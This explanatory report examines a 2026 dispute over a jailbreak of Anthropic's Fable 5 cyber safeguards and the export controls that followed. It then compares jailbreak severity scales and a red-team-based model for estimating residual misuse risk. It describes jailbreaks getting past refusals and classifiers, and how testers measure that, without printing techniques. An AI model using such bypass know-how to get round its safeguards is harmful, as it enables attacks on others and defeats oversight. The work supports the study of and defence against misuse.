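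The exploit code also casts doubt on Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor. Anthropic classes exploit writing as high-risk dual use, which Fable is supposed to block. The company answers that every model it tried could write this particular exploit, so an attacker gained nothing from it. That is a good answer about uplift, but the safeguards still failed to block the exploit. The statement of 12 June mentioned only the identification of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit.

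Anthropic had a stronger case when it warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company this way. UK AISI and other testers have repeatedly found jailbreaks in the leading models, including universal ones in OpenAI's. If every successful bypass led to a recall, very few models would remain on the market.

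### What the government had to go on

The administration did not intend to treat every company this way. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. The government worried about what the model might produce when its safeguards failed, while Anthropic pointed to the outputs seen so far. Both could be right, and only a test on harder flaws would have shown whether the gap was serious.

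The need to act quickly also supports the government's side to some extent. Fable had been public for three days, the warning came from a company with a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, and other companies were calling too. If officials could not tell how far the bypass went, a short pause was a defensible precaution, since Anthropic could restore access later but could not undo an attack. This argument is much weaker for a pause of two and a half weeks, which gave the government and Anthropic plenty of time to test the bypass.

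But the bypass does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the model without its cyber safeguards and did not need a jailbreak. Other concerns fit that part of the order better. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

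Tom's Hardware also cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in conversations about the jailbreak. If that suspicion did influence the decision, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addressed only part of the government's case, and perhaps not the most important part.

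The government has published very little that would help outsiders judge. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic* (Wong, 2026) reports that a White House spokesperson called the jailbreak "very serious", but the administration shared few details. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He did not describe the evaluation's findings, and when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he said the letter had not been reviewed by other departments because the law did not require it.

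Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had told federal agencies to stop using them. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some restrictions on exporting AI models may be warranted, said that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. The public evidence does not show whether the dispute influenced the decision. A published technical assessment would have let people judge the decision on its merits, and the motive would have mattered less.

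On 12 June, the government had Amazon's report and Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the same report, but the public had not seen it. Anthropic published its conclusions without data, and the government published almost nothing. The detailed list of models that could match Fable's results came out only on the day the controls ended. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, noted on 26 June that the severity of the bypass was still contested. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and try variants, which would have addressed the biggest gap in Anthropic's argument. The process would also test the jailbreaks and their variants on other companies' models, which would have addressed the biggest gap in the government's argument.

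### A jailbreak claim that Anthropic rejected

Soon after Fable 5's launch, in the same week as Amazon's finding, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers about subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. It said that Fable had not produced some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that a wider check of recent usage had found nobody getting past the safeguards to produce dangerous material.

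Anthropic mainly argued that Pliny had overcome the model's trained refusals but not its classifiers. But trained refusals are safeguards too, so getting past them is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if a harmless one. Anthropic counted only bypasses that give real help with serious harm, and it also judged how much help the answers gave. A few screenshots are weak evidence of a dangerous bypass, and the company's unpublished review is only somewhat better evidence against one.

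The claim may still have influenced the government. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions that reports from Amazon and another, unnamed researcher had alarmed the administration.

### Security experts against the ban

Many cybersecurity professionals thought the order would do more harm than the bypass. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. By 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research".

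The signatories argued that attackers could use many other models, including Chinese ones, while American defenders would lose some of their best tools. They also complained that Fable's safeguards were already so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day. The signatories know what defenders need, and their evidence on that point is strong. They were less able to judge the bypass, because Moussouris was the only one who had read Amazon's report.

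The letter also described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. If Anthropic is right, losing access to Mythos 5 significantly hurt defenders, but a bypass that reached its full abilities would also have been seriously dangerous. The letter can't easily claim that harm while dismissing that danger, though it could still be right that this bypass did not reach those abilities.

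Moussouris wrote that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour described in the report, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defence.

### The repair

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which refers to "diversion risks", the danger that technology reaches people who should not have it. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, again citing an evaluation of those risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Glasswing partners outside the United States waited longer for Mythos 5.

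In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. It also offered officials earlier access to future models, began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks, and opened a programme for outsiders to report them.

The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained in consultation with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is little guide to how the classifier would handle a new variation or a persistent attacker. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

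When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic found in its own comparison that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws Amazon had used, so for those flaws the classifier mostly changes which Claude model responds. It makes a real difference only if the bypass could also have been used to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, a possibility Anthropic had played down.

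Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure. Moussouris saw this as confirmation of her warning. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos and must use the more restricted model. She was right that a repair would hinder defenders somewhat. Her claim that no meaningful repair was possible looks weaker if the 99% figure is accurate, though she would probably reply that blocking useful work is not a repair.

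The government testers' favorable review of the safeguards is known only through Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI has relevant experience. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes weaknesses that CAISI found in earlier versions of the company's classifiers. CAISI also belongs to the department that imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company, but that department was looking for a way to end the dispute. "Extraordinarily strong" is not a measurement, and without CAISI's own account of what it tried and how often it succeeded, readers can't tell how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

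The reported verdict is also awkward for the government, because if the original safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is harder to see why one bypass justified shutting the model down. Officials might answer that strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, or that they were mainly concerned about who had access to Mythos, but they have not made either argument in detail.

Fable 5.1, the next version, has an even wider safety margin because it is better at hacking. Anthropic says it nevertheless produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The company defines false positives here as uses the classifier is not meant to block. If that definition excludes harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose, security workers may not have noticed much improvement.

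## Scales for grading how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the US government disagreed for much of June 2026 about how serious Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was, and they had no common scale for measuring it. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had already suggested criteria, and the Frontier Model Forum followed with a proposal in November.

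### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from it, and ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon it could cause real harm.

| Axis | Question for the grader | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Nothing that existing tools don't offer |
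| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks and types of attack does it work? | Many different ones | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | The model does most of the work, on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

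Anthropic uses capability gain to cover skill at hacking and ease of weaponization to cover skill at handling language models. A jailbreak that helps even experienced hackers, but that only an expert prompter can operate, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. False alarms reduce the capability gain. If a model lists twenty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which two.

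The grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 25 times as serious as a medium one.

Two rules modify the sum. Under the first, if the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and records CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. This makes sense for a scale of marginal risk, because even a technique that works every time adds no harm if it gives attackers no new capability.

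The other rule lets graders raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but doesn't let them lower it. Anthropic says they might raise it if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak exposes one critical flaw in widely used software or becomes more dangerous in combination with other unfixed jailbreaks. The ban on lowering the level presumably exists because a developer would often prefer a lower one and could usually think of a reason for it. The ban also reflects a judgement that understating a serious jailbreak is worse than overstating a minor one.

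### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component that a huge number of programs used to record their activity. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Anthropic describes a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. In December 2021, if no other tool or model could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe because it would have greatly increased attackers' capabilities. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would add no capability and be rated CJS-0.

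The lower score is a reasonable guide to action, because fixing this jailbreak would hardly hinder attackers. But it means a severity score is valid only for a particular date. By contrast, the security industry rates software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Log4Shell's base score has stayed at 10 since 2021.

An old CJS score can be too high because open-weight models have improved since it was given. They have been catching up with closed models in about half a year, so if a developer rates a jailbreak CJS-3 in June and leaves it unfixed, an open-weight model might offer the same help by December, and a new assessment might give CJS-0. An old score can also be too low. A secret technique scores zero for discoverability until somebody posts it online, and it may unlock much more if it works on the developer's next model. A score should therefore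 come with its date, the model version and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison. The draft sets no schedule for regrading old jailbreaks.

Changes in the baseline can also make trends misleading. If a company reports ten high-severity jailbreaks in one half-year and two in the next, its safeguards may have improved, or its rivals' models may have caught up.

The same problem affects the whole industry, since scores fall when every developer's models become better at hacking. How far they fall depends largely on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's first outline of the scale, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces, included other, weaker AI models among existing tools. It did not specify whether a rival's model counts only with its safeguards working or also after a jailbreak. If jailbroken models count, two companies with equally poor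 safeguards could each cite the other's model and score jailbreaks of their own at zero.

One solution would be to compare the jailbroken model with rival hosted models whose safeguards are working and with open-weight models whose refusals have been removed. This would overstate the gain for an attacker who already has a jailbreak for another company's model, but it would prevent a jailbreak from being graded as less serious because a rival's safeguards are weak. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach.

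The best argument for a moving baseline is that developers need it to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, since a jailbreak that adds nothing beyond the baseline should come last. A moving baseline is much less suitable for telling the public how dangerous models have become. A developer could serve both purposes by publishing the CJS level with a plain description of what the jailbroken model could do.

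### The think tank's four axes

CNAS published its criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but differ in some important ways.

| CNAS axis | Range | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | From one prompt, to many in one subject, to many across several subjects | Breadth |
| Depth | From a single exchange, to a conversation, to long tasks that the model carries out itself | None |
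| Unlocks | From minor or already available abilities to severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | From one sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy | Discoverability |

Depth is the most useful addition. When UK AISI tested Fable 5, it found a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within hours and extended it to multi-step tasks within days, though the extended version was unreliable on long tasks. CNAS's axes would record that difference directly, while the CJS scale would reflect it only indirectly, perhaps as a lower capability gain or more work for the attacker. A separate axis seems better now that the most worrying misuse, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, involves models working for hours with little supervision.

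CNAS's universality measure covers all subjects, whereas Anthropic's breadth measure counts only offensive cyber tasks. CNAS doesn't separately measure how much skill an attacker needs once they have the technique, although its diffusion measure partly covers this. Its "Unlocks" measure combines how harmful an ability is with whether attackers could get it elsewhere, so its baseline, like Anthropic's, changes with what is available elsewhere.

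CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to assess each jailbreak and the government to choose a response to match. The response could be a patch, broader repairs to the safeguards, identity checks or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. The government could also help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target. CNAS gives no points or formula, which leaves room for judgement, but two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about whether to switch off a model. Anthropic's scale produces a level but does not attach a particular response to it, so a government and a developer could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-3 and still argue about what to do.

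### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes, which suggests that the Forum built on the July draft. Ferreira's brief list omits discoverability, but that is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it.

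The Frontier Model Forum is a natural place for a common scale, because it describes itself as an industry-supported nonprofit and counts support for new standards among its main tasks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and its *Publications* page records that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members therefore include all four companies that Resilient Cyber names as drafting the CJS scale, as well as two large developers that it does not name. OpenAI's participation would matter most, because testers have found universal jailbreaks in its models. But members aren't committed to every proposal, and it is unconfirmed which of them have agreed to use the CJS scale.

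It is also unconfirmed whether the proposal covers anything besides cybersecurity. The Forum has published work on biological and nuclear risks, so it has the expertise to extend a scale to them, but Anthropic's axes would need changes first. The CJS scale gives its highest capability score to help that experts would value. In biology, developers also worry a great deal about help for novices, and OpenAI's "High" threshold specifically refers to them. A jailbreak that lets a novice do what any trained biologist can do might be extremely dangerous, but a scale designed around experts could give it a middling score.

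### Adding up the scores

The scores on each axis are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without showing how far apart they are. A capability gain of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the difference may matter more or less than two points of discoverability. Adding the scores treats every one-point step as equal. The following example, with invented scores and every axis running from 0 to 4 for simplicity, shows what can go wrong.

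| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert-level help with attacks, hard to use, known to one trusted tester | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Slight help for beginners, easy to use, posted online | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The beginners' jailbreak gets a much higher total. It is certainly more likely to be in use today, but the expert-level jailbreak would be far worse if it leaked. A single total does not show this difference, which a developer would want to know when deciding what to fix. The graders could raise the expert-level jailbreak's rating at their discretion but could not lower the beginners' jailbreak's rating, so ratings may drift upwards over time until "high" no longer attracts much attention.

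Adding the scores is mathematically reasonable if they work like logarithms. Harm depends roughly on the gain from each attack multiplied by the number of attacks, so the underlying quantities should be multiplied, and adding their logarithms does this. If one extra point on any axis always triples the risk, for example, the expert-level jailbreak's scores represent 3⁴ × 3¹ × 3¹ × 3⁰ = 3⁶, and 6 is the sum of its points. Anthropic may have had something like this in mind, since it calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit".

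This defence also explains why the scale needs its zero rule. On a logarithmic scale, a score of zero multiplies the risk by one, so a jailbreak that gave attackers no extra capability could still get a high total from the other axes. The rule prevents this by ending the calculation when the capability gain is zero.

But the defence of adding the scores works only if a one-point increase represents multiplying by the same factor on every axis, and the draft doesn't show that it does. Anthropic and its partners could test this by asking experts to rank a large set of jailbreaks without using the scale, then checking whether the totals produce a similar order. Until someone runs that test, developers should publish the four scores along with the level.

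*Jailbreak Evaluation* describes how 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI systems, instead uses a weighted formula to score each jailbreak from 0 to 10. The weights show how much the designers think each factor matters, but someone still has to justify them. 0DIN also gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on many companies' models. The CJS scale could give it a lower score if jailbroken rivals counted as existing tools, because jailbreaking any one model would then give attackers little they couldn't get from the others. A government worried about a wave of attacks would probably find 0DIN's treatment more useful.

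### Graders with an interest in the result

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model benefits from low scores. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide alone when to update safeguards. This is one side's account, since Gleave leads FAR.AI, the group behind the four-model jailbreak test, but Gleave has long experience of dealing with these companies. Testers benefit from high scores, which bring them more attention and sometimes more money.

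The rule against lowering a score gives only limited protection, because a biased grader can start with low scores. The capability gain score is especially sensitive, since a zero there decides the overall rating. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would apparently rate CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same. Officials could have replied that the score should reflect the hardest flaws the technique could reach. With the scale, both sides would have focused on that question, but they would have needed further testing to answer it.

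Published criteria still make biased grading easier to challenge. An outsider can ask why a developer gave a jailbreak a 1 for breadth, which is more productive than arguing about whether it was "narrow". Software companies often rate flaws in their own products too, and this works tolerably well because other people can examine the flaw and publish a different rating. That is harder with a dangerous jailbreak, which the developer has good reason to keep secret. An independent body with access to the technique, such as CAISI or UK AISI, would therefore need to check at least the most serious cases and any case where the developer claims the capability gain is zero.

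Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and would prefer that it belong to an organization such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its work on software security. The essay's author discloses being a founding member of OWASP's project to develop a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which is a reason for some caution, but the concern about ownership is sound. The companies seem to be moving in the other direction. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

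### What software flaws can teach

CVSS gave the security industry a common way to describe how severe a flaw is, and Anthropic cites it as an example to follow, but organisations have also misused its scores. For years many used them to decide which flaws to repair first, although a moderate flaw may attract far more attackers than a severe one. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that considers other facts, such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

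The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The CJS scale improves on plain severity by including discoverability and ease of weaponization, which both affect how likely misuse is, but neither factor measures whether anyone is actually using the jailbreak.

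Developers of hosted models can detect whether a jailbreak has been used more easily than most software companies can detect attacks on their products, because the attacks pass through the developers' own computers. After learning of a jailbreak, a developer can search its stored traffic for earlier uses and deploy one fix for all its customers, whereas a seller of ordinary software often has to wait for thousands of customers to install an update. These advantages don't apply to open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers.

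Resilient Cyber also argues that scores should reflect where a model is running. The same jailbreak does more damage to a company if its model controls important systems than if the model only answers customers' questions. This is a good point about attackers who hijack somebody else's AI system, but it matters less for the misuse that the CJS scale mainly covers, in which attackers run the model themselves and give it whatever tools they like.

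Jailbreaks are also harder to count than software flaws, because a jailbreak can have endless variations, while a software flaw usually has an identifiable cause in the code that a repair removes. FAR.AI's expert produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 from one stock of building blocks, and it isn't obvious whether a grader should count them as 385 jailbreaks or a handful. The choice affects the scores, because a family of techniques may be broad even if each member is narrow. Anthropic allows a higher level for jailbreaks that are worse in combination, but this helps only if the grader notices the connection.

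### Why one jailbreak's severity is not a model's residual risk

A severity score describes a single jailbreak. Residual risk covers all the harm that gets past the safeguards, so it also depends on how many people attack the model and how many of them the developer catches.

Suppose a trusted tester finds a critical jailbreak, and the developer fixes it two days later, before any attacker has used it, so it causes no damage. Suppose also that criminals use a low-severity jailbreak 10,000 times over six months, and each use leads to an extra $500 of damage, or $5 million in all. The critical jailbreak was still worth fixing first, because it could have done much more harm, but a list of severity levels would give a poor idea of how much damage each one caused.

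The severity of the worst known jailbreak also depends on how hard people have looked for one. A company that pays experts to attack its model for months will probably find more severe jailbreaks than one that barely tests, so its record could look worse even if its model is safer. If governments or customers treated a high score as proof of a dangerous model, companies would have a reason to stop looking for jailbreaks.

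Some misuse never receives a severity score because nobody had to defeat a safeguard. The studio that used Claude to play invented people on dating apps sent requests that looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic's biology classifier allowed the orthopoxvirus grant application by design. Any harm that resulted would still be part of the model's residual risk. A CJS-0 jailbreak can also add to residual risk, which includes harm that attackers could have done with other tools. The CJS scale deliberately excludes that harm.

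Tests of a whole model come closer to measuring residual risk. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, measures a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's rate of acceptable answers in normal use and its rate under attack by publicly known jailbreaks. A smaller gap doesn't always mean fewer unacceptable answers under attack. A model that falls from 95% to 80% has a gap of 15 points and gives unacceptable answers 20% of the time under attack, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5 points but gives them 45% of the time. Neither measure includes the number of attackers, the chance of catching them or the damage they would do, so a developer would have to estimate those separately.

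## From red-team results to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could use red-team results to estimate a model's residual risk before deciding whether to release it. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and others work at the AI safety group Redwood Research and elsewhere.

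A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could help attackers and argues that safeguards keep the risk low. Clymer and colleagues wrote a control case, so their imaginary developer has already found that the model would be dangerous without safeguards.

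### Defining the harm and the attackers

The developer wants to show that the model won't add more than a certain amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial losses per year. It sets this threshold beforehand by turning a phrase in its safety policy, such as "high risk", into a number.

The case then focuses on one route to harm and one type of attacker, a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

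This makes the problem manageable, but the developer also has to claim, based on expert judgement, that the model couldn't push the risk over the threshold in any other way. That claim would have been hard to defend for Claude in 2026, when the known misusers included Russian spies and the five biological cases all involved scientists. A developer could write separate arguments covering experts and states, but it would need red-teamers as capable as those groups.

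### Measuring the effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests covering what a novice would need along the chosen route. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

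Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer doesn't ban the testers. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would have lost to a ban. A separate red team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts. The developer then combines the testers' results and extrapolates them to longer periods.

How quickly testers find their first jailbreak may matter less than how long it keeps working. Even the six hours AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 is very little time for someone planning a project of many months.

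Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has discovered. Suppose a novice needs the model's help on each of 180 days, and a jailbreak takes six hours to find. If the first jailbreak keeps working, the safeguards add six hours to the novice's work. If the developer blocks the current jailbreak every day and each replacement takes six hours to find, they add 1,080 hours, or 135 eight-hour days. This example is only illustrative, and it assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak. But it shows why a developer can't measure how much protection its safeguards provide with a test that stops at the first successful jailbreak.

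### The uplift model

The red team's result is one of seven inputs to what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How attackers vary in the time they will spend | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the model | Expert judgement |
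| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the model and no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day when nothing is blocked | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |

The expected damage per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. Multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying by D gives the damage. The developer does this once for a world without the model, using p_none, and once for a world with the model and its safeguards, using p_post. The uplift is the second result minus the first. (The paper prints p_pre in the formula for the world without the model, apparently by mistake.)

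The red team's result determines p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who needs r answers would take r/Q days to get them from an unprotected model. Safeguards add E(r) to that time but don't change the chance of success for an attacker who gets all r answers. In this risk model, safeguards reduce risk only because some attackers give up first.

The following example uses invented figures. Each year 100 novices begin an attempt. Those who finish the work have a 10% chance of success, and each success does $100 million of damage. The work takes 24 months without the model and six months with the model if it has no safeguards. The red team finds that safeguards add 12 months, for a total of 18.

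If half of the remaining attackers give up every three months, an average of 1.56 out of 100 last for 18 months. The expected damage is 1.56 × 10% × $100 million, or $15.6 million a year. Without the model, an average of 0.39 attackers last the full 24 months, and the expected damage is $3.9 million a year. The uplift is therefore $11.7 million, which is below a threshold of, say, $20 million.

Now suppose the experts have misjudged the attackers' patience:

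| Time for half the attackers to give up | Damage without the model | Damage with the unprotected model | Damage with safeguards | Uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 months | $0.24 million | $125 million | $1.95 million | $1.71 million |
| 3 months | $3.9 million | $250 million | $15.6 million | $11.7 million |
| 6 months | $62.5 million | $500 million | $125 million | $62.5 million |

The safeguards and the red team's findings are identical in all three rows, but the highest uplift is more than 35 times the lowest. If attackers are twice as patient as the developer assumed, uplift that it estimated to be well below the threshold is actually three times the threshold. More red-teaming wouldn't reveal the mistake, because red-teamers measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, not how soon attackers give up.

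### Are the testers as good as the attackers?

Clymer and colleagues try to make their red team better than the novices it represents. The developer hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. Red team members own no shares in the developer, since shareholders might prefer not to find a reason to delay a release. They can attempt the requests in any order and, unlike real novices, they learn how well each answer scored.

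Testers have less freedom than this in some real tests, such as Anthropic's contests with Gray Swan, so a developer would need to adjust the results before using them in this kind of safety case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) says that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have.

Testers also can't commit crimes, so Clymer and colleagues ask experts to allow for illegal ways around a ban. This adjustment may be large, given how useful stolen keys were to the extortion group GTG-50014.

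A red team may be better at finding jailbreaks than any individual novice and still miss one that thousands of novices are looking for, since only one of them has to find it and post it online. The imaginary developer's red team therefore keeps working after release, searches the internet for new techniques and can buy them on black markets with a novice's budget. This works well for jailbreaks that people publish or sell, but not for those that circulate among a few friends.

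### Does effort deter attackers, and how many are there?

The uplift model depends on extra work making attackers give up. This is plausible for novices, but there is little data on how quickly they give up, since failed attackers rarely explain why they stopped. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But a capable model might also lead more people to try, or help them do more damage when they succeed.

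Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI, allowed for these effects in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how AI changed the number of attackers, the attempts each made, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the increase in risk across the scenarios, and none was consistently the most important. If that is right, Clymer and colleagues' model could leave out much of the uplift, at least in cybersecurity. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, for example by assuming more attempts than it expects.

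But it's hard to know how many attempts to assume for a conservative estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, had them discuss their disagreements, and then asked again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't be more than one. Still, any error in the number of attempts changes the result in the same proportion. In the example above, doubling the attempts from 100 to 200 would raise the uplift from $11.7 million to $23.4 million, which is over the threshold.

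The experts' estimates also spread more widely as the tasks that the AI could do became harder, so they are least certain for the most capable models, where developers need them most. Murray and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models, which would be much cheaper. The language models gave similar probabilities but often much lower estimates of uplift in the quantities, and with more confidence. A developer that relied on them could easily get a figure that was too low and too precise.

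The capability tests behind p_pre are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach top scores on the public biology tests, and that it's hard to tell what those scores mean for work in a real laboratory.

The chance of success without the model also changes over time. If open-weight models cut the work in the example from 24 months to 12, attackers would do better using them than spending 18 months getting around the safeguards. The model's uplift would then be about zero, even though the danger to the public had increased.

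### When a jailbreak becomes public

A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy would immediately invalidate the red team's estimate of effort. Clymer and colleagues propose three policies to address this. The developer releases the model only if its estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing the safeguards after release. If it predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it fixes the problem within a month, by restricting access if necessary.

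Even in a simulated worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working and stay broken, a developer that acted within a month would have two months to spare. The risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices still needed months of work even with the model's full help. People already partway through an attempt finished sooner.

The three-month figure comes from example settings and would be different for another threat. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, but news of a working jailbreak could lead more people to try. A developer can also act in time only if it notices the problem.

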